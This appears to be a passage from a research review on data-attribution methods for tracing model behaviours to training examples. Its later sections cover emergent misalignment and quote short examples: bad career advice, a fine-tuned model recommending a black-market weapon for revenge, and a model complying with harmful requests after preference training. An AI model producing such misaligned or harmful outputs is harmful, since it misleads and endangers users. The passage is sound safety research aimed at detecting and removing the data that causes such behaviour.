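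Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on image, text and audio features. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while rescaled scores were close to the actual effect. The two methods agreed when there were far more examples than parameters or when regularization was strong. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, the same researchers prove bounds that explain when a Newton step is much more accurate than an influence function, again for convex models.

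The guarantee for rescaled scores assumes that different examples mostly affect different directions, which may not hold for the data behind a disposition. Suppose ten examples each add a curvature of 1 along the same direction, five with gradient $g$ and five with $-g$. Removing the first five should move the parameter by $5g/5=g$. The influence function predicts $5g/10=0.5g$, and rescaling raises this only to $5g/9\approx0.56g$. Scores for thousands of similar pieces of bad advice could underestimate their combined effect in the same way, since each piece has little leverage but together they supply most of the curvature.

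The effects of removing individual examples can also fail to add up because the query is a curved function of the parameters. Heo and colleagues account for this by adding the term $\tfrac12 s^\top H_f s$ to the summed scores, where $s$ is the group's total parameter shift and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the query. Suppose that removing either of two near-duplicate examples shifts the parameters by 1 along a direction in which the query's loss has slope −1 and curvature 0.5. Removing either one lowers the loss by 0.75, so the separate effects sum to 1.5, but removing both shifts the parameters by 2 and lowers the loss by only 1.

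With this term, their estimates matched the results of group retraining substantially better on six combinations of datasets and models, from logistic regression to a small convolutional network. They also used it to choose instruction-tuning data for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where it beat earlier influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks. In that experiment, choosing data by ordinary influence scores did worse than choosing at random. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so a list of them can be highly redundant even if every score is accurate.

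## Pretraining tests in which the source is known

A method's scores can predict a retrained model's loss fairly well even if the method ranks the wrong documents highest. To test the highest-ranked documents for behaviors with a known source, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted a property from a pretraining corpus and kept only the queries that the model then got wrong. They used these queries to compare gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and they say nobody had done this for pretraining data before.

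### Deleting a property from the corpus

They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The largest model had 356 million parameters. For each property, they trained another model from the same initialization, but without the sentences that contained the property. Four of the properties were grammatical:

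- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands, where a question word has to stay next to its noun: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

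The filters for reflexives and polarity items matched words, while the other two used an automatic parser. Sindlinger and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that only 62% of the sentences the wh-island filter flagged were real cases, and that the filter missed 38% of the real ones.

The other properties were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings of the question. The researchers tested only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, and for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted sentences that mentioned just one. They repeated the factual test with a model trained on Wikipedia.

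The table covers the largest models. Random guessing would give 50% on the grammatical tests and about 0.1% or less on the facts.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Queries only the full model got right | Queries only the filtered model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
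| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The attribution test uses the queries that only the full model got right. Some of them may be there by chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and some answers would differ even if the deleted sentences had no effect. The last column suggests how many. If chance differences are about equally common in both directions, they account for more than half of the factual queries but almost none of those about polarity items or quantifiers. Some of the queries that only the other model got right have a real cause, though, since deleting sentences about Warsaw, for example, can stop the model from wrongly naming it as the capital of another country.

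### Which matrix finds the deleted sentences

Each query is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so Sindlinger and colleagues scored a random sample of five million sentences. For grammar, the sample had the same proportion of sentences with the tested construction as the corpus. For facts, they added the deleted sentences about each fact to the sample. A sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels most of what the two have in common. This subtraction improved precision substantially for reflexives and polarity items, but using the correct version alone gave fairly similar results for quantifiers, wh-islands and facts. Someone tracing a disposition could apply the same subtraction to a misaligned and an ordinary reply to the same prompt.

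The three methods used the same normalization and compressed each weight matrix's gradient to the same size, so almost the only difference between them is how they treat curvature. The table gives precision at 10, in percent, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
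| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-islands | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four. On facts, TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, but the best precision was only 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Gradient similarity was more than twice as precise as TrackStar on wh-islands, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest method.

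TrackStar's matrix is built in a way that suppresses whatever the queries have in common, which may explain that result, since the wh-island queries all share the pattern being traced. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the reflexive queries also share a construction, and TrackStar did better than gradient similarity on those.

The choice of matrix also changes which sentences rank in the top ten. On wh-islands, K-FAC's top ten contained 5.0 true sources on average and TrackStar's contained 1.5, so the two lists must have differed by at least 3.5 sentences on average. By the same reasoning, the lists from K-FAC and gradient similarity must have differed by at least one or two sentences for each property. The actual differences could be larger, because two lists with the same number of true sources could still have no sentence in common.

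BM25, a standard keyword search, uses no gradients. It scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. On reflexives, its precision was 100%. But subtracting the score for "herself" from the score for "himself" leaves mostly the pronoun to search for, and the filter counted any sentence with a reflexive pronoun as a true source. BM25 also matched K-FAC on wh-islands, which is puzzling. The two versions of the example question contain the same words and BM25 ignores word order, so subtracting one score from the other should give every sentence zero. The result may depend on how the software orders ties. On the other two constructions and on facts, BM25 did worse than the best influence method.

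Compression probably lowered the precision of all three influence methods. Sindlinger and colleagues kept 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, measured the effect of compression by retraining GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. TrackStar's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.26 with their largest compressed gradients, 0.18 with a quarter as many numbers and 0.13 with a sixteenth as many. The setting that scored 0.18 kept between 2,304 and 9,216 numbers for each weight matrix, similar to the compression in the grammar tests. EK-FAC, run without compression, scored 0.39.

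Li and colleagues also tested the identity matrix, which the Bergson comparison on GPT-2 left out. Using the identity reduces the influence score to a plain dot product of gradients. With the largest compressed gradients, the dot product had an LDS of 0.06, compared with 0.31 for LoGra, which adds an empirical Fisher. Curvature made a large difference in this test, though normalizing the dot product might close some of the gap.

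### How closely the rankings agree

Researchers can compare rankings with each other even when they don't know the true sources. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for the variants of K-FAC and EK-FAC on the 5.6-billion-token model, and Dai and colleagues did it for the choice of labels. Both measured agreement between rankings with Spearman rank correlations.

| What changes | Rank correlation |
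|---|---|
| Labels from the data instead of the model, within EK-FAC | 0.998 |
| EK-FAC's eigenvalues instead of K-FAC's, applied the same way | 0.97 or more |
| The fused scheme instead of the sketched one | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Query batching instead of either of the other schemes | 0.20 to 0.75 |

The eigenvalue correction hardly changed the order or the precision at 10. With the sketched scheme, precision at 10 averaged 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC across the four constructions. With the fused scheme, K-FAC's precision was 54.1%.

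By contrast, K-FAC's eigenvalues caused almost a third of the lost LDS in Hong and colleagues' tiny networks. Damping may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues used none, while Sindlinger and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. If a few eigenvalues are very large, most of the others are far smaller than the damping, which makes their curvatures nearly equal under either matrix. Normalization also helps hide such differences.

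Query batching's low agreement is surprising because its curvature matrix is the same. The difference comes from compression. Query batching compresses only the query gradients, while the other two schemes also compress the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues found the error from query batching negligible, but they weren't subtracting two nearly equal scores. If a sentence scores 0.50 for the correct version of a query and 0.48 for the incorrect one, an error of 0.02 in either score is as large as the difference between them.

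The disagreement may matter less at the top of the ranking. The Pearson correlations, which depend more on extreme scores, were higher (0.55 to 0.85). Query batching was never the most precise scheme, but it trailed the best one by at most six percentage points. The comparison does not show which ranking is closer to the truth. It covers only 16 query pairs for each construction, and the correlations include only sentences that contain the construction. Sindlinger and colleagues treat it as a rough guide to how the schemes relate.

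Dai and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels in a preliminary test with one model and one construction, on a sample of 500,000 sentences. The top 60,000 sentences under the two versions overlapped by 97%, whereas two unrelated rankings would overlap by 12%. This is good evidence that using the empirical Fisher within EK-FAC is harmless for a model like theirs, but much weaker evidence for a model that has memorized a small fine-tuning set, where the two kinds of labels differ most. The overlap could also be lower among the top ten sentences.

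None of these comparisons repeats the training run. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single seed, and the rankings might differ more between two seeds than between EK-FAC and K-FAC.

### What the "wrong" sentences have in common with the query

Most of K-FAC's top-ten sentences that lacked the full construction still contained part of it. For example, a query about a polarity item could retrieve a sentence with a negation but no polarity item, or one with a polarity item but no negation. For reflexives, precision was much higher in the models trained on less data. With more training data, the top ten shifted toward related constructions.

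Even the correct retrievals usually matched the query's wording. For the largest model, 96% of the correct sentences for a reflexive query contained the same pronoun as the query, and 3.5% contained a different reflexive. For polarity items, 79% contained the same item. The success on grammar therefore comes largely from shared words. A disposition such as giving harmful advice has no characteristic word, so these precision figures may overstate how well it can be traced to training data.

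For facts, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. For the query "Paris is the capital of France", most of the list might mention Paris but not France. Such sentences can still contribute to the model's answer. They are far more common than sentences with both names, and they make the model more likely to output "Paris" in general, which can be enough for it to pick the right answer from a list of candidates. Between 4% and 9% of retrieved sentences stated the relation for a different answer, and 2% to 13% contained a phrase such as "capital of" with neither entity.

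The scoring also makes these results look worse than they are. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a factual retrieval as correct only if it mentioned both entities. But for less common entities, they had also deleted sentences that mentioned only one, so a deleted sentence that K-FAC retrieved could be scored as incorrect.

### Tracing facts in a much larger model

Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used TrackStar to trace facts in their eight-billion-parameter model. They treated sentences that state a fact as its known sources, but they did not retrain the model without those sentences to check that it had learned the fact from them.

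On Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.365, compared with 0.592 for BM25 and 0.620 for Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. TrackStar did better than BM25 when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one step on each retrieved sentence. Its top ten raised the fact's probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25's top ten and 0.52% for the sentences known to state the fact. In the full pretraining corpus of 365 million passages, TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% and BM25's by 0.83%. But TrackStar put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 51.5% of the facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25.

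Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction. However, the one-step test is biased toward gradient methods, because a training step follows the gradient and the test therefore resembles what those methods calculate. The test also measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may be small even if the model learned the fact from that passage early in training. Chang and colleagues suspect this saturation for very common facts, for which TrackStar retrieved fewer passages that stated the fact.

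They also tested which parts of TrackStar's matrix matter. The versions below all normalize the gradients.

| Correction | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the fact's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each gradient entry divided by its typical size | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| The same, plus an empirical Fisher from the training data | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| The same, with the query matrix mixed in (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.90% |

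Dividing each gradient entry by its typical size corrects only the diagonal, but it found the stated facts as well as the version with the larger matrix did. The empirical Fisher did improve the one-step result. The improvement in finding stated facts came from the query matrix, which does not estimate the training loss's curvature. TrackStar's advantage on facts is therefore weak evidence that the empirical Fisher is a good curvature matrix.

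A method's measured performance also depends on how many candidates it has to search. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong candidates for each fact, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the lower score mostly to TRAK's margin gradients, the way it applies its correction, and its lack of normalization. Results from a few hundred candidates may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method will work on a pretraining corpus.

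Many of TrackStar's misses were partial matches. For moderately common facts, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Some passages supported the answer indirectly. For example, when asked about a Dutch writer's native language, the model answered "Dutch", and the top passage said that the writer was born in Amsterdam. Others were noise, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

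Tracing the model's mistakes is closer to the task of finding the source of an unwanted behavior. Chang and colleagues looked up the training passages behind 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "actor", when the benchmark expected "comedian". Only 7.1% of retrieved passages supported the wrong answer, and far more matched just part of a name. Such mistakes often come from associations spread over many passages rather than from a single false document.

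The retrieved passages stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training. Tests on GPT-2-sized models may therefore understate how often influence functions would find directly relevant text for a current model.

### Deleting indirect evidence for grammar

Dai and colleagues tested whether the apparently wrong retrievals matter by deleting them and retraining. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they combined several hundred sentence pairs into a single query. The query loss gives more weight to pairs where the model's preference for the correct sentence is weak, so the gradient reflects what the model has not yet learned well. An investigator could combine many prompts that test for one disposition in the same way.

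They ranked the corpus with damped EK-FAC and set aside every sentence that their filters flagged as an example of the phenomenon. They then deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same initialization with the same data order. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and word frequencies.

Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than in the control for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 44. Deleting the sentences ranked for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3.

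The table gives accuracy after deleting different groups of 60,000 sentences, for the five phenomena that had enough direct examples to delete.

| Phenomenon | Random | Chosen by BM25 | Direct examples | Chosen by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Verb agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
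| Passives | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Superlative quantifiers ("at least", "more than") | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

Deleting the sentences selected by BM25 had almost no effect here, so sharing words with the queries wasn't enough to make a sentence important. Surprisingly, deleting direct examples did less damage than deleting the sentences selected by EK-FAC. This doesn't show that direct examples matter less in general, because Dai and colleagues drew them at random and left between 13% and 87% of them in the corpus, while they chose the indirect sentences for their high scores. A fairer comparison would delete the direct examples with the highest scores.

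Some of the drops are too large to be explained by lost knowledge alone. A model that knew nothing would choose the right sentence from a pair half the time, but accuracy fell to 40% on the superlative quantifiers and from 55% to 6% on sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized". Deleting the sentences that most favor the right answer leaves behind those that favor the wrong one, so the retrained model may learn to prefer the wrong answer. The same could happen with a disposition. A large change after deleting the highest-ranked documents shows that they affect the behavior, but not that the behavior came only from them.

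Direct examples were concentrated near the top of the rankings. Sentences with a quantifier after "there" made up 1.2% of the corpus, but 90% of the 100 highest-ranked sentences and 15% of the top 60,000. Across all the phenomena, the median share of direct examples in the top 60,000 was 5.7%. A top-ten list can therefore look very precise even though most of the influential data further down the ranking is indirect.

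The indirect sentences tended to share structure with the phenomenon. In the 11 phenomena for which this could vary, they met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random control. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" ranked highly for queries about which noun a reflexive refers to. It illustrates a similar rule, but the filter didn't count it as direct evidence because its subject doesn't contain a relative clause.

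Dai and colleagues deleted only sentences ranked by EK-FAC, so their experiment doesn't show whether the curvature was necessary. Deleting sentences ranked by gradient similarity might have done as much damage.

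## Removing the examples blamed for misaligned behavior

A disposition may not leave recognizable traces in a training corpus the way a grammatical rule or a fact does. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain makes a model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025 in models fine-tuned on insecure code, and later researchers produced it with wrong advice on medicine, cars or careers. Harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect, so the bad examples seem to be the cause. But if every example in the dataset is bad, labeling examples as good or bad doesn't help identify which ones caused the behavior.

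### A query built from graded replies

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some bad examples matter more than others, using three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time, in a single pass with rank-32 LoRA adapters. They then asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil, and sampled ten replies to each. A second language model rated every reply from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and replies rated below 3 counted as misaligned. Misaligned replies were very rare before fine-tuning but made up more than 40% of replies afterwards.

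The attribution query uses the same kind of ratings. Let $s_{xk}$ be the rating of the $k$-th reply $y_{xk}$ to question $x$, and $\bar s_x$ the average rating for that question. Apart from sign and scale, the query gradient is

$$q=\sum_x\sum_{k=1}^{10}(\bar s_x-s_{xk})\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_{xk}\mid x).$$

Suppose four replies to a question have ratings of 1, 1, 8 and 8. The average is 4.5, so each misaligned reply gets a weight of 3.5 and each aligned one gets −3.5. Anything the four gradients have in common, such as the part that comes from writing in English, cancels out in the weighted sum. A question whose replies all have the same rating contributes nothing. By a standard result from reinforcement learning, the weighted sum also estimates the direction in parameter space in which the average rating falls fastest. The query is therefore close to what the retraining experiment measures,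 unlike the loss on one chosen reply.

Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and with gradient similarity, using only the adapters' gradients. They measured gradient similarity as the cosine between the two gradients at the final checkpoint. Cosine divides out the gradients' lengths, so the two methods may differ in normalization as well as in the curvature matrix.

### What removal did to the misalignment rate

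Each removal experiment involved retraining the model 12 times, with four initializations and three data orders. The table gives approximate misalignment rates for the career-advice dataset. The model trained on all the examples had a rate of 45%. The other ranking in the table comes from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies.

| Examples removed | Ranked by influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
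|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 20% | 40% | No significant change |
| Lowest-ranked 20% | Almost 55% | 47% |

Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model trained for the same number of steps, made almost no difference to the results. Rankings by training loss or by length predicted little or nothing.

The choice between EK-FAC and gradient similarity mattered much less. Across the three datasets, EK-FAC produced a slightly larger gap between removing the most and the least influential examples.

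Removing a random fifth of the data did not change the rate of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the scores. Influence scores add up across a group, so if the average example promotes misalignment, removing a random fifth should reduce it. Models trained on a random 5% of the data were even slightly more misaligned than models trained on all of it. The rate seems to depend far more on the mix of examples than on their number, so the scores are useful here for ranking examples but not for predicting how much removing them will change the rate.

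This may also explain why removing the most influential examples had a modest effect. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points above the random baseline, the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points below it, and the rates in between mostly followed the ranking. Suppose the top fifth alone would give a rate 15 points above average, and the rate depends on the average strength of the training examples. Removing that fifth would then lower the rate by only $0.2\times15/0.8\approx4$ points. This is close to the measured drop of five points, but the same reasoning doesn't explain the rise of almost ten points from removing the least influential examples.

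Training on only a small selection shows the differences between examples more clearly. One choice of 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%. When examples were repeated to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% reproduced most of the misalignment, and the least influential 1% caused very little.

The top-ranked career advice is blatantly wrong. One example tells an aspiring digital marketer to avoid all courses and post randomly on social media. Another tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Advice at the bottom of the ranking is often merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But when Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence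 and potential harm, the ratings correlated only moderately with influence. Selecting data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence did.

An example's influence may partly reflect how well it teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad advice within the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Learning the narrow task may be hard to separate from becoming broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and found none that improved broad alignment without raising the training loss.

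### Similar effects don't mean the same examples

Two methods can reduce misalignment by the same amount while removing different examples, so the small gap between EK-FAC and gradient similarity doesn't show that curvature hardly affects which examples are blamed. Each method removes 1,180 of the 5,900 examples. Suppose that 2,400 examples promote misalignment strongly and equally, and the rest promote it weakly. Two methods that choose only from the strong group would reduce misalignment equally, even if their lists had no examples in common. If each method picked from that group at random, the lists would share about half their examples.

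The experiment also can't reliably detect small differences in quality between rankings. Each retrained model gave 440 replies, so with 12 models, sampling the replies contributes at most about 0.7 percentage points to the standard error of an average rate, and differences between training runs add more. Because the best available ranking lowers the rate by only five points, one ranking could be somewhat better than another without the difference being clear in the results.

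Paulo and colleagues plot the removal results for both methods in their appendix, but they don't report the overlap between the two lists or the correlation between the two sets of scores. An investigator who wants to read the blamed examples, rather than just delete a fifth of the data, needs those figures. An experimenter could test which method is right where they disagree by removing only the examples that EK-FAC ranks in the top fifth and gradient similarity does not, then doing the reverse. Examples on both lists would stay in the training set, so they couldn't make the two methods' results look alike.

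### Agreement across seeds and models

The ranking also depends on the training run. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, the rank correlation between the influence scores was 0.75 to 0.85. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means the top fifths of two rankings share about 65% of their examples. So around a third of the blamed examples would change if the developer trained the model again with a different seed. The fraction would probably be larger for a top-ten list.

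K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97 in the pretraining tests, and a difference that small would matter less than the choice of seed. For models trained on bad advice, it is unknown whether switching from EK-FAC to gradient similarity changes the ranking more than a new seed does.

Correlations between different models were far lower. They ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs on the automotive data, and some were negative on the career and education data. Noise between seeds can't explain all of this. If noise limits any correlation to about 0.8, correcting for it raises the range of 0.3 to 0.6 only to about 0.4 to 0.75. These cross-model figures come from gradient similarity, which Paulo and colleagues chose for its speed.

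Retraining confirmed the disagreement. Removing the examples with the highest scores from a Qwen or Llama model usually affected OLMo less than removing those with the highest scores from OLMo itself. Scores from other models still worked to some extent, and the best source was sometimes a model from another family. Similarity in size or family didn't reliably predict how well the scores would transfer, so a developer can't assume that a small model's scores will identify the examples that matter most for a large one.

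The disagreement also suggests that an example's influence depends on more than its text. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* similarly argues that the effect of harmful examples depends on the dataset's structure and on how difficult the tasks are for the model.

### Recognizing bad advice is a different task

WildGuard rated all the examples in the bad-advice datasets as harmful, so Paulo and colleagues had to rank them by its underlying probabilities. To test WildGuard more fairly, they trained models on a mixture of half bad and half good advice. WildGuard's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, was 0.9998, while EK-FAC's was 0.9171. Even so, removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top 20%.

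Half the training examples were bad advice, but the experiment removed only a fifth of the data. All of the examples selected by WildGuard were bad advice, as were about 96% of those selected by EK-FAC. After removal, bad advice made up 37.5% of the remaining data with WildGuard and 38.5% with EK-FAC. Because these shares are so close, the outcome depends mainly on which bad examples remain, and EK-FAC seems to have removed bad examples that were slightly more potent.

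A benchmark that scores attribution methods by how well they separate harmful from harmless data would have ranked the two methods in the opposite order. Detecting harmful examples is the same as finding the examples responsible for a behavior only if all harmful examples have the same effect on it.

An earlier workshop paper by Jaburi and colleagues, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), used the same kind of judge-scored query. According to Quirke and colleagues, filtering by its attribution scores reduced emergent misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard, and in some cases more. Sindlinger and colleagues count it among the studies that don't clearly isolate the property they trace. If deleting examples reduces the behavior, that shows the examples contributed to it, but not which of their features did.

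A general model used to look for a particular failure may do better than a classifier trained to detect harmful content. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how coherently and how broadly a dataset pushes a model toward misbehavior. These ratings helped a classifier find problematic examples it had missed without them. Removing flagged examples from a real dataset of conversations usually reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

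### Changing the query instead of the matrix

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) kept EK-FAC in *Concept Influence* but changed what they traced back to the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each an even mixture of ordinary and bad examples. The bad examples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to math problems. A language model then graded how "evil" or sycophantic the fine-tuned models' replies were.

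Their conventional query was the loss on the replies that showed the trait most strongly. The alternative uses a concept vector $v$, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the trait. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a query text $x$, the influence score for a training example $z$ becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a_\ell(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

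Only the first factor is new. It measures how changing the parameters would increase the activation at layer $\ell$ along the trait's direction, regardless of the words the model would then produce. Weights in later layers can't affect that activation, so they no longer contribute to the score.

In one example, a fine-tuned model was asked how to get revenge. It recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks and freedom-of-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic and added up each group's influence. The most influential groups were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking when they used the conventional query, but about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when they used the concept vector.

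In the removal tests, the concept query also beat the conventional query on all four datasets and both traits for Qwen, and the results for Llama were broadly similar. The two queries used the same matrix, but their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except the medical one.

The concept query's advantage may come partly from a weak baseline. The conventional query did not subtract ordinary replies, so it kept the parts of a misaligned reply that were unrelated to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues' weighted query removes some of that material without a concept vector. The concept query and the weighted query might agree more closely with each other than either does with a plain-loss query.

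*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It replaces the usual loss with a log-odds loss that focuses attribution on the relevant tokens. In a retraining test on facts, this change improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and the plain gradient dot product by up to 4.9 times. These methods use very different matrices, so the change must address a problem they share.

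These results suggest that when tracing a disposition, the definition of the query affects the ranking more than the choice between reasonable curvature matrices. This is an inference across studies with different models, data and measures, and no single experiment has tested it. The pretraining tests on grammar are evidence against a more general claim, because K-FAC was clearly more precise than gradient similarity with the same queries. Some changes to the query also make little difference. Paulo and colleagues got very similar results with queries built from 22, 36 or all 44 questions, and queries from one category of question also worked for the others.

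The missing experiment would score the same fine-tuning data with each combination of two queries and two curvature matrices, giving four rankings. Their correlations would show which choice changes the ranking more, and retraining would show which one improves it. When the query is a plain loss, a curvature matrix might also help by suppressing irrelevant features that a better query would already have removed. In that case, studies with different queries could reach opposite conclusions about the same matrix.

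### Curvature for helpful and harmful examples

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) suggests that how much curvature helps depends on which end of the ranking an investigator needs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 8,500 training pairs to predict which of two summaries people prefer. They computed each training pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, using conjugate gradient for the inverse Hessian. They then ranked the training pairs by influence and by gradient similarity, removed the examples at either end of each ranking, and retrained.

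Removing the 10% of examples that influence functions ranked as most harmful to accuracy raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points compared with training on all the data. Removing the examples that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful did about as well as removing examples at random. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful examples. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful reduced it only to about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias conclude that curvature is important for finding harmful examples and less important for finding helpful ones.

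The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The 1.5-point gain was not statistically significant, because the test set had only 1,000 pairs. The two methods also agreed strongly on which examples were the worst. If they remove nearly the same examples, a difference in accuracy after retraining is hard to attribute to the matrix.

Agreement on the most helpful examples was close to chance, so curvature changed this end of the ranking the most. If the inverse Hessian were close to the identity for helpful examples, as Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate in their explanation, the two methods would have agreed on them. The ranking may instead have suffered from solver error rather than from curvature itself, because their procedure draws a new batch of 20 examples at every conjugate-gradient step, which can make the solution noisy.

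"Harmful" also means something different here. In the preference study, a harmful example lowers the model's accuracy on the validation pairs. An investigator tracing misalignment wants the examples that promote it, which correspond to the helpful end of the preference ranking. If the preference result carried over, it would favor gradient similarity for this task. Paulo and colleagues found a slight advantage for EK-FAC, which doesn't support that, but they also used a different baseline and solver.

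### Attribution from activations

Kowal and colleagues also show how concept influence relates to methods without parameter gradients. Replacing the Hessian with the identity turns their score into

$$v^\top J_x J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z),$$

where $J_x$ and $J_z$ are the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters for the query and the training example, and $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Replacing $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity as well leaves only $v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. They relate this to projection difference, which compares the activations for the training reply with those for the model's own reply and measures how far the difference points along $v$. Vector filter is simpler still and uses only the activations for the training reply.

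The second replacement is more drastic than the first, because the product $J_xJ_z^\top$ describes whether a parameter change made for one text affects the other. Even so, the shortcuts often worked about as well as influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with vector filter and 142 with projection difference, compared with about 1,160 for influence functions, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC. The shortcuts were least reliable when the training data looked nothing like the behavior. On the math mistakes, vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples.

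Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) tests a similar method on a problem that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Afterwards, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between the new reply and the old one over 150 prompts that showed this change. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and the rejected reply matched this average.

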